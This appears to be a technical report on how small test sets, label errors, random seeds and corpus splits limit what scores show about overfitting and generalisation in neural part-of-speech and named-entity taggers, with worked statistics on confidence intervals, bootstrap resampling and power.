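# Small test sets and stress tests for neural taggers: what each can show about overfitting and generalisation

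## What taggers do and how they are usually scored

A tagger is a program that assigns a label to each word of a text. In part-of-speech tagging, the labels are grammatical categories such as noun, verb and preposition. In named-entity recognition (NER), the tagger finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, a place, an organisation or some other type. Both tasks are mostly steps toward other tasks, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) mention parsing, question answering and information extraction in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Researchers usually judge a tagger by a single score on a fixed set of hand-labelled texts that were not used in training.

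*Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, the web page of a 2003 competition at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), includes a short sentence with both kinds of label. The sentence has seven units, or tokens, including the full stop.

| Token | Part of speech | Entity label |
|---|---|---|
| U.N. | proper noun (NNP) | organisation (I-ORG) |
| official | common noun (NN) | none (O) |
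| Ekeus | proper noun (NNP) | person (I-PER) |
| heads | present-tense verb (VBZ) | none (O) |
| for | preposition (IN) | none (O) |
| Baghdad | proper noun (NNP) | place (I-LOC) |
| . | punctuation (.) | none (O) |

Part-of-speech tagging is hard mainly because many words have more than one possible category. "Heads", for instance, can be a plural noun or a verb. In two English corpora that Jurafsky and Martin describe, only 14 to 15% of the vocabulary is ambiguous, but those words are so common that they make up 55 to 67% of running text. Names in NER can be ambiguous too, as "Washington" may be a man, a sports team, a city or a government. Unlike part-of-speech tagging, NER also requires the tagger to identify where each name starts and ends, because a name can span several words.

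### Counting correct labels

Token accuracy is the share of tokens that receive the correct label. If a tagger calls "heads" a plural noun and gets everything else right, it scores six out of seven, or 85.7%. Good English part-of-speech taggers score about 97%, which sounds better than it is. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, points out that a tagger earns as much credit for a full stop as for a hard word. The taggers of about 2010, with a token accuracy of 97.3%, got only about 56% of sentences entirely right. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the fall. A sentence in the test data has 23.7 tokens on average, and 0.973 to the power 23.7 is 0.52. (The real figure is a little higher, presumably because errors bunch together and sentences vary in length.)

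For NER, token accuracy is a poor guide, since most words belong to no name and a program that marked nothing at all would still be right about most of them. The usual practice is to count whole names. Precision is the share of the names marked by the tagger that are correct. Recall is the share of the names in the text that the tagger found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

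Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* set the rule that a name counts as correct only if it matches the hand-labelled name exactly. Most later work has followed this rule.

The example sentence has three names. Suppose a tagger finds "U.N." and "Baghdad" but marks "official Ekeus" as the person. Two of the three names it marked are correct, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the three true names, so recall is also 2/3, and F1 is 66.7 out of 100. The tagger gets no credit for locating Ekeus, and its one mistake counts twice, as a false name and as a missing one. Now suppose it had missed Ekeus completely. Precision would be 2/2, recall 2/3 and F1 80. Both outputs give six of the seven tokens the right entity label, but the one that misses Ekeus scores more than 13 points higher on F1.

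This is also common in real data. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, sorted the errors of one NER system on the CoNLL-2003 development data. Of 887 errors, 649 were names that the system had found but given the wrong type, boundary or both. Tuning a tagger specifically for F1 therefore pushes it toward leaving doubtful names unmarked. Manning did not think this undermined a decade of NER research, because in his view many measures are fine until someone optimises for them.

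The count also depends on small conventions. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the first word of a name, I marks each later word in it and O marks everything else, so "Jane Villanueva" becomes B-PER, I-PER. (The table above follows an older variant, which uses B only for a name that comes directly after another of the same type.) A neural tagger can output a sequence that the scheme does not allow, such as an I with no B before it, and the score then depends on how the scoring program handles it. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, compared two scorers and found that one gave F1 scores about 0.5 points higher on CoNLL-2003. That difference is about the same as the 0.45-point gap between first and second place in the 2003 competition.

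### Training, development and test data

Researchers divide labelled text into three parts. They train the tagger on the training data and use the development data to make decisions that training does not settle, such as how long to train or which design to keep. They then score the finished tagger on the test data, ideally only once. A standard split is a fixed division that everybody uses, so that a difference between two published scores reflects the taggers and not the texts.

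Two such splits have dominated work on English. The one for part-of-speech tagging divides the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled corpus, into sections 0–18 for training, 19–21 for development and 22–24 for testing. The one for NER comes from CoNLL-2003 and uses Reuters news text. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) built one neural network for several tagging tasks and tested it on both splits, measuring token accuracy for parts of speech and F1 for names.

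| Part | Wall Street Journal | CoNLL-2003, English |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 38,219 sentences, 912,344 tokens | 14,987 sentences, 203,621 tokens |
| Development | 5,527 sentences, 131,768 tokens | 3,466 sentences, 51,362 tokens |
| Test | 5,462 sentences, 129,654 tokens | 3,684 sentences, 46,435 tokens |

The CoNLL-2003 test set contains 5,648 names. Its stories date from December 1996, a few months after the training and development stories, which date from the end of August that year. The test stories still come from a single news agency, just as the other corpus comes from a single newspaper.

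### Taggers in use in 2026

In *Larger-Context Tagging*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2021) sorted the neural taggers then in use into two designs. The first passed the words and characters of a sentence through networks trained for the task and ended in a layer that picked the best sequence of labels. The second put a small classifier on top of an encoder, a network such as BERT already trained on large amounts of raw text. Developers build this second kind of tagger by fine-tuning the encoder, which means training it further on labelled examples. *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025) still treats the encoder design as the baseline to beat.

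The alternative is a general-purpose language model, which a user can either prompt with descriptions of the labels and perhaps a few worked examples, or fine-tune much like an encoder. Recent comparisons rank these approaches differently. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested taggers on medical case reports with 113 entity types, using a lenient score that accepts partly matching names. The best language model given only instructions reached an F1 of 33.7. Two fine-tuned BERT taggers reached 83.6 and 84.1, and fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters reached 88.2 to 91.4.

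Prompting did far better in *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), which used texts of international law and seven entity types. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.3 with five examples in the prompt and 79.3 without them, against 84.9 for the best fine-tuned encoder. The much shorter list of labels and the choice of models probably each explain part of the contrast, since the Japanese comparison prompted only models whose parameters anyone can download. On German text, prompting without examples gave average scores of only 43.0 to 50.7 in *NER-D* (2026). For part-of-speech tagging, *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models beat traditional taggers by 10.93 percentage points on medieval Catalan and by about 5 points on two other medieval collections.

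Language models also complicate scoring. An encoder labels each word in place, but a language model usually writes out a list of names, which can break off before it is complete. When Han and colleagues raised the output length limit for their fine-tuned models, F1 rose by 5.2 to 8.5 points with no change to the models.

### Three meanings of overfitting

The word "overfitting" covers three separate problems in this field, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

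In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting noise in the training data. A large network can reproduce accidental details of its training examples, including annotators' mistakes. Manning, for example, found "newsweekly" labelled as an adverb in the Wall Street Journal training text. A tagger that is overfitting keeps improving on the training data while its score on the development data stalls or falls. The common remedy is to stop training at that point. Han and colleagues stopped training their BERT taggers after 15 passes through the data with no improvement in the development score.

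A research community can overfit to a test set even if no tagger has trained on it, by using it repeatedly and keeping whatever scores best. This is called adaptive overfitting. If twenty variants of a tagger are equally good, and chance shifts each one's test score independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.56 points above that variant's true level. The next team will then start from that variant. Collobert and colleagues wrote of a "great temptation" to optimise a system for one benchmark.

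In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) distinguish adaptive overfitting from the ageing of the data. If repeated use of a test set has inflated the scores, they should drop even on a fresh sample of the same kind of text, whereas if the data has only aged, they should drop only on newer text.

The problem remains with language models, because someone has to choose the output format, the wording of the prompt and the number of examples. Choosing them by test score means fitting the test set. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight language models on CoNLL-2003 with several output formats. The average F1 was 93.59 when names were bracketed inside the sentence and 61.62 when they were given as lists of character positions. Skura and colleagues correctly used their development data to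 choose the number of examples.

The remaining sense is memorisation, in which the tagger stores which label goes with which word or name and makes little use of the context. Two simple programs show how well a tagger can score by memorisation alone. One gives every word the part of speech it had most often in the training data, and Jurafsky and Martin put its accuracy at about 92%, five points below the best taggers. The other, the baseline of the 2003 competition, marks only names that occur in the training data with a single type. CoNLL lists its F1 as 59.61 on English, just below the weakest of the sixteen entrants at 60.15, and as 30.30 on German. How well memorisation alone works evidently varies a good deal between corpora.

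It helps a tagger to remember that Baghdad is a place, but relying on memory becomes a problem when the name is new or the context calls for a different label, as when a sports report uses "Washington" to mean a team. To find out whether language models depend on memory, Zhan and colleagues replaced the usual entity labels with arbitrary symbols, and concluded that the models were not merely reciting stored pairs of name and label. The swap breaks a stored link between "Baghdad" and the label "LOC", but the models can still use their knowledge that Baghdad is a city, so the test cannot show how much they use the surrounding sentence.

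### Generalisation and stability

A tagger generalises if it stays accurate on text it was not trained on, including text from other periods or sources and text with unfamiliar constructions. Manning noted that the accuracy of part-of-speech taggers drops markedly when the topic, period or writing style changes. Stability is a different property. A result is stable if the score, or the ranking of several taggers, changes little when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training), how the corpus is split, or an irrelevant detail of the input.

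Repeating a run does not test whether the labels are right. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in British conversation several times, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters the output). At the two lowest temperatures, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gave exactly the same labels on every run. GLM-5.1's labels varied somewhat between runs but were more accurate. Scores can also vary between training runs. A tagger may do as well on new text as on old when its scores are averaged over many training runs, while any single run scores well above or below that average.

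A score on a standard test set usually comes from one sample of text, from one source and period, and often from one trained copy of the tagger. A respectable score can hide fitted noise, adaptive overfitting, memorised names, poor generalisation or instability. This report covers which of these failures one modest test set can reveal.

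## How much a test set of a given size can show

A test score is an estimate from a sample. The same tagger would score slightly differently on another batch of text from the same newspaper, and the size of the test set largely determines how large the difference is likely to be.

### The error in a measured accuracy

Suppose that a tagger would label a proportion p of all the newspaper's tokens correctly, and that the test set is n tokens picked independently at random. Count each correct token as 1 and each wrong one as 0. One such score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n of them has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

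SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 97% accuracy on 1,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tokens.

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, here from 95.9% to 98.1%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. It also uses the measured accuracy in place of the unknown p, which fails badly near 100%. If a tagger makes no mistakes in the sample, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that how often the textbook interval contains the true value varies erratically, and that the usual rules about when it is safe to use are unreliable. The Wilson interval is one of the two they recommend for small samples.

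The Wilson interval leaves p unknown. It contains every value of p for which the measured accuracy, p̂, lies within z standard errors (z is 1.96 for a 95% interval):

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Measured accuracy | Tokens | 95% Wilson interval |
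|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100 | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 97% | 1,000 | 95.7% to 97.9% |
| 97% | 10,000 | 96.6% to 97.3% |
| 97.74% | 129,654 | 97.66% to 97.82% |

The last row uses the size of the Wall Street Journal test set. A tagger that scores 97% on 1,000 tokens could plausibly be anything from mediocre to better than the best published systems of 2010.

Researchers are again debating which interval to use, because many tests of language models are small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the central-limit formula for such tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that it fails on sets of fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests with known true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and Bayesian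 intervals had the intended coverage.

Taggers are a harder case than that average because their accuracies are so close to 100%. If a tagger's true accuracy is 97% and the test set has 100 tokens, the textbook interval contains the true accuracy only about 80% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it about 97% of the time. Both figures follow from the binomial distribution. The number of mistakes matters more here than the number of tokens, and a tagger with 97% accuracy makes only about 30 mistakes in 1,000 tokens.

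### Sentences and articles as clusters

These intervals assume that tokens are independent, which they are not. A tagger labels each word partly from its neighbours, so one error can cause another. Errors also cluster in hard sentences, such as headlines in capitals or lines of football results. Names recur within an article, so a tagger that labels a politician as a place once will probably do so again.

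Survey statisticians express the cost of such clustering as a design effect. Suppose that the tokens come in groups of m, and that the scores of two tokens in the same group have correlation ρ. In the variance of a group's total score, each of the m tokens contributes p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ times that amount. Compared with independent tokens, the variance is larger by a factor of

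1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor. Dividing the number of tokens by the factor itself gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

Manning's figures give a rough estimate of ρ for part-of-speech tagging. Taggers got 56% of sentences entirely right, compared with the 52% expected if errors were independent. If clustering of errors within sentences explained the whole gap, ρ would be about 0.01, assuming that accuracy across sentences follows a beta distribution. With 23.7 tokens per sentence, the design effect would then be 1.23. A test of 1,000 tokens would be equivalent to about 810 independent tokens, and the interval for 97% accuracy would widen slightly, to between 95.6% and 98.0%.

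Articles may matter more than sentences because they are longer. The CoNLL-2003 test set has 231 articles of about 200 tokens each, and at that length a ρ of only 0.005 doubles the variance.

In tests of language models, the effect of clustering varies widely. Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score about half the time.

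Researchers have been slow to apply this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding, from the same year, that standard errors from typical language model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Software for this now exists, including *evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons. Its developers say all its routines are decades old.

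### Resampling for F1

F1 has no formula as simple as the one for accuracy. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of names the tagger got right, FP the number it marked wrongly and FN the number it missed. The denominator depends on how many names the tagger chose to mark as well as on the text, so there is no fixed n to divide by.

The usual way round this is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets by resampling the one at hand:

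1. Draw articles at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Add up TP, FP and FN over the drawn articles and compute F1 from the totals.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole articles keeps together the sentences that share names and topics. Zhu (2020), in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, proposed resampling in blocks because sentences from one article are not independent. If a corpus does not record where articles begin, whole sentences are the next best unit. Resampling single tokens would split names and ignore the clustering altogether.

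The CoNLL-2003 test set contains 5,648 names. If we treat an F1 of 93 on it as 93% accuracy on independent names, the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way. A bootstrap over articles would probably give a wider margin.

The bootstrap is unreliable when it has few units to draw from. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow with at most 100 items. They recommend a Bayesian interval instead, but it gives each item a single outcome, such as a correct, false or missed detection. That suits document retrieval better than NER, where a boundary error is both a false and a missed detection. It also makes no allowance for clustering. Qiu found that drawing whole templates from a set of ten gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. For simple accuracy-type scores, Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary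 interval by the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. There is no such tested remedy for an F1 score from ten articles, so its interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty.

### What a small sample leaves out

Intervals describe the average over the text, but a small test set may contain no example of a particular difficulty. If a construction occurs in one sentence out of 500, the probability that it is absent from a random sample of 200 sentences is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 0.67. The sample would have to contain about 1,500 sentences to have a 95% chance of including the construction at least once.

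One example of the construction is of little use for measuring a tagger's accuracy on it, and a large standard test set does not help much. The 5,462 sentences of the Wall Street Journal test set would contain about 11 examples. If a tagger got all 11 right, its error rate on the construction could still be as high as 24%.

That last figure comes from a bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is e, the probability of n independent cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. For 30 cases, it is 9.5%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so a tester who wants to rule out an error rate above 1% needs about 300 cases without a mistake. The cases have to be independent, so thirty copies of one sentence with different names count as far fewer than thirty cases.

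Random sampling is therefore an inefficient way to learn about rare constructions. Searching for them or writing them takes much less work, which is the main statistical argument for stress tests.

### Comparing two taggers

Researchers more often want to know which of two taggers is better than how good either one is. If both have labelled the same test set, checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because the tokens that both get right and the tokens that both get wrong do not help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the rest. Let b be the number of tokens that only the first tagger gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the taggers are equally accurate, b and c should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

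χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Two taggers that score 97.0% and 97.8% on 1,000 tokens differ by eight correct tokens. If only the better tagger is right on ten tokens and only the other is right on two, McNemar's statistic is 64/12, or 5.3, which is significant. If those counts are 24 and 16, the accuracies are the same but the statistic is 64/40, or 1.6, which is not significant. Running the test therefore requires the taggers' outputs, not just their published accuracies. McNemar's test also assumes that tokens are independent, so a bootstrap over articles that recomputes the difference each time is safer. For F1, one can swap the two taggers' outputs on a random selection of articles, recompute the difference, and repeat this thousands of times to see what differences chance alone would produce.

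A result that is not significant may mean only that the test set was too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that it would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommended estimating power by simulation before running a comparison. For two taggers, their procedure works like this:

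1. Assume a true difference in accuracy, and a rate at which the taggers are both right or both wrong on the same token. Together these fix the expected shares of b and c.
2. Generate an artificial test set of n tokens from those shares.
3. Apply McNemar's test, and record whether the result is significant and favours the tagger that is really better.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The proportion of successes is the power.

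Running the simulation for a range of assumed differences shows how large a difference must be for power to reach 80%. The agreement rate can come from the development data. Card and colleagues have published notebooks that do the calculation.

A shortcut is also available: the minimum detectable effect is roughly 2.8√(d/n), where d is the share of tokens that exactly one of the two taggers gets right, n is the number of tokens in the test set, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for 5% significance) and 0.84 (for 80% power). If d is 2%, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.3 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 tokens and about 0.11 points on the Wall Street Journal test set. These figures make no allowance for clustering.

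Card and colleagues applied their method to GLUE, a benchmark made up of language-understanding tasks. None of the tasks is tagging, but the researchers analysed only those scored by accuracy, where each item counts as right or wrong. The figures describe the field as of May 2020. The last column is the average improvement over a baseline in papers that claimed a new best result.

| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
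|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed gain was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power, and suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

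Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. On SST-2, a minimum detectable effect of 1.02 points implies a standard error of about 0.36, so an observed gain must exceed roughly 0.7 points to be significant. A true gain of 0.57 points can reach significance only when chance pushes the observed gain above that threshold. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published gains will be too large on average.

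Prompted language models can give different answers from run to run, so averaging several answers per question is another way to gain power. In a worked example with 198 questions, Miller showed that averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs reduce only the noise in the answers, not the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. Trained taggers also vary between random seeds, and none of these tests accounts for that variation if each tagger was trained only once.

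### Errors in the labels

A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong labels. Purely random annotation mistakes would lower every tagger's score by about the same amount. But many mistakes are systematic, and on those a tagger that has learned the annotators' habits from the training data scores better than one that tags the words correctly.

Manning collected evidence of this for part-of-speech tagging. In an early experiment for the Penn Treebank, two annotators working from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of tokens. When they corrected the output of an automatic tagger, as the annotators of the final corpus did, they disagreed on 4.1%, perhaps partly because both accepted the tagger's labels. Manning then examined 100 errors made by his own tagger on the development data. In 15.5% of them the reference label was plainly wrong, and in another 28% the annotators had been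 inconsistent or the guidelines did not specify a label. For instance, the treebank labels "'30s" as a number about as often as it labels it as a plural noun, so a tagger cannot reliably predict which label the reference will have.

If that sample is typical, bad or arbitrary labels account for about 1.2 points of the 2.7% error rate. This is roughly ten times the smallest difference the Wall Street Journal test set can detect. A statistically significant gain of 0.2 points could come entirely from better predicting how the annotators labelled decades.

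CoNLL-2003 also contains wrong labels. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for names where many imperfect taggers agreed on a label that differed from the corpus, then checked those names by hand. They found 421 wrong labels among the 5,648 in the test set, including a "Wednesday" labelled as an organisation. A tagger with an F1 of 93 makes about 400 errors on the same data, so the test set has about as many wrong labels as the tagger has errors.

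Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary with who checks them. Five annotators hired for *CrossWeigh* (2019) corrected the test set by hand and found at least one error in 186 sentences, or 5.4%. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) endorses those corrections but rejects many by Reiss and colleagues as wrong. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) went further than either and changed 9.4% of the test labels, using links to Wikipedia to decide, for example, whether "China" meant the country or its football team. They also inspected 100 supposed errors by a strong tagger on the original data and found that in 47 the tagger was right and the label wrong. After relabelling and retraining, the figure was 6 in 100.

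Does any of this change which tagger comes out ahead? Reiss and colleagues wrote that their corrections left the ranking of the sixteen entries in the 2003 competition unchanged, but the scores they printed show otherwise. The fifth and sixth entries swap places, and the eighth drops to tenth. All the pairs that changed order had been less than 0.4 F1 points apart, and the larger gaps survived. Rücker and Akbik's results fit this pattern. Two of their taggers scored 93.94 and 93.84 on the original corpus, and 96.98 and 97.08 on the cleaned one, so the order reversed. (The first gap was smaller than the variation between training runs, so it may never have meant anything.)

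On the original CoNLL-2003 labels, then, differences of a few tenths of a point are not good evidence that one tagger is better, even if they are statistically significant. Scores on different corrected versions cannot be compared either. The same tagger design scored 93.94 on the original corpus, 94.32 on Reiss and colleagues' version and 96.98 on CleanCoNLL. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) has since added another corrected test set, intended for analysing the remaining errors.

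### More text from the same source

Even if annotators corrected every label and the test set grew without limit, the interval would shrink to a single value, the tagger's accuracy on that one newspaper. This would not show how accurate the tagger is on other text.

The design effect shows why, if whole sources take the place of sentences as the clusters. Let a tagger's accuracy vary between sources with variance σ_b², and let σ_w² be the variance between tokens within a source. A test set with m independent tokens from each of k randomly chosen sources estimates the average accuracy over all sources with a variance of

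σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Adding tokens per source reduces only the second term. With a single source, the first term stays at σ_b² however large m becomes. If accuracy typically differs between newspapers by one point, ten times as much Wall Street Journal text would narrow the margin in the first table from 0.08 points to 0.03 but leave the one-point uncertainty about other newspapers unchanged.

A test set from one source also cannot show how large σ_b² is. Qiu demonstrated this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu took samples of 40 tasks and computed 95% intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories. The intervals contained the score on the full benchmark 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 53% of the time when they came from two, and never when they came from one, because resampling a single repository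 returns the same 40 tasks every time. Estimating σ_b² for a tagger requires text from other publications, periods and kinds of writing.

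## Whether a result survives retraining and a new split

Researchers can retrain their taggers and split their existing corpus differently to learn more from it before looking for text from elsewhere. A published score depends on the random seed, how the sentences were split between training and test data, and which of many trained models the researchers chose to report. Any of these can determine which of two similar taggers appears better.

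### Training again with another seed

The random seed determines a network's initial parameter values, the order of the training examples and, in many designs, which units are switched off at each training step. Different seeds therefore produce different trained networks, which may fit the training data equally well but still differ on new text.

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, measured how retraining affects the scores of two NER systems from 2016. Both used LSTMs, as most taggers did before BERT. Ma and Hovy had reported a higher F1 on CoNLL-2003 than Lample and colleagues and concluded that their system was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych ran the code for both systems many times, changing only the seed.

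| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The medians rank the two systems in the reverse of the published order, and none of the 86 runs reached Ma and Hovy's published score. The medians are only 0.17 points apart, while each system's scores span about one point, so a single run of each could easily have put either system ahead.

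Reimers and Gurevych trained about 50,000 LSTM networks on five tagging tasks. For part of this work, they drew 1,830 configurations at random, varying settings such as the number of layers, and trained each one twice with different seeds. For NER, the two runs differed by a median of 0.38 F1 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. The largest difference was on a task that involves marking every mention of an entity, where the same configuration scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with the other.

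For part-of-speech tagging, the median difference was 0.17 points of accuracy. Reimers and Gurevych used only the first 500 training sentences, because they thought any gain above 97% accuracy would probably be due to chance. Seeds probably matter less with the full 38,000 sentences.

Some findings held up well in these comparisons. A final layer that chooses the best label sequence for the whole sentence beat one that labels each word separately in 90.5% of 232 NER configurations, with a median gain of 0.66 points. This is much better evidence than a gain of the same size from a single pair of runs.

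Differences in random seed alone can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that one tagger design is better than another. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained 100,000 copies of one tagger on each of seven tasks. They divided the copies at random into two groups and compared them in pairs, as if the groups were rival designs. On the English CoNLL-2003 data, 31% of the pairs differed significantly at the 5% level under a bootstrap test. On the other tasks the figure ranged from 11 to 34%.

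The bootstrap test is valid here. It checks whether one trained copy would beat another on more text of the same kind, and often it would, but that doesn't show that its design is better. The size of the seed effect also explains the 31%. The reported figures imply that a single score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.30 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.30 × √2, or about 0.42. A difference of about 0.42 is also just enough for significance on this test set, and about a third of differences are larger than one standard deviation.

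The remedy is to compare groups of runs. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the average scores of 25 copies from each group, the rate of false positives fell to 5.2%, about what a 5% test should give. Fewer runs also help. This is how far apart two averages for the same tagger can be through seeds alone (95% of pairs are closer than this):

| Runs averaged on each side | Difference in F1, English CoNLL-2003 |
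|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.18 |

### Seeds and pretrained taggers

A fine-tuned encoder starts every run from the same pretrained parameters, but there is only weak evidence that this makes its scores vary less. *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022) gives standard deviations over five runs for BERT taggers on scientific text. On four of its corpora, they range from about 0.1 to 1.3 F1 points, no smaller than those of the older networks.

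*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) is the broadest study, covering 61 NER datasets in 51 languages and three multilingual encoders, with ten seeds for each combination. When a tagger trained on one dataset at a time, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 1.15 to 1.59 F1 points, depending on the encoder. A few very unstable datasets raised these averages, and most datasets were below one point. Training on all the datasets together reduced the averages to between 0.61 and 0.81. This fits the warning in *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) that seeds matter most when training data is scarce, and that some runs fail altogether.

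Sälevä and colleagues also resampled the test sentences, which gave standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points, about as large as the seed effect. They concluded that a gap of less than 3 to 4 points on any one of these datasets is not significant. That rule is probably too strict for two taggers that label the same sentences, especially if the researcher averages each tagger's scores over several seeds.

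Results on other language tasks are similar. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports an accuracy variance of 18.2 over five seeds on one small benchmark, a standard deviation of more than four points. It also finds no evidence that 42, a popular seed, works better than others.

Single runs are still common. *OpenMed NER* (2025) reports one run per biomedical dataset and defends this by citing the stability of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. According to the paper, scores vary by less than 0.1 F1 points "once the random seed is fixed". But repeating a run with the same seed should give nearly the same tagger under any method, so this stability does not show how much the score would change with a different seed.

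### Dividing the corpus again

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined whether the ranking of English part-of-speech taggers depends on the standard split. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported to have the best result of its time. They could not compile or run three of these. The other six were TnT (2000), the Collins tagger (2002), LAPOS and the Stanford tagger (both 2011), NLP4J (2016) and Flair (2018), the only neural network among them.

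Gorman and Bedrick first retrained the six taggers on the standard Wall Street Journal split. The ranking matched the published one, and every pairwise difference was significant under McNemar's test. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same newspaper text with labels revised by a single experienced annotator. The ranking was the same, but Stanford's lead over LAPOS was not significant.

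They then made twenty random splits of each corpus, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and retrained every tagger on each split. Because running twenty tests makes a false positive more likely, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here from 5% to 0.25%. The table compares each tagger with the next one in the ranking. It shows the gap on the standard split, in percentage points, and the number of random splits, out of twenty, on which the newer tagger was significantly better.

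| Comparison | Penn Treebank: gap | Penn Treebank: splits | OntoNotes: gap | OntoNotes: splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 | 0.57 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 0.28 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 0.48 | 20 |

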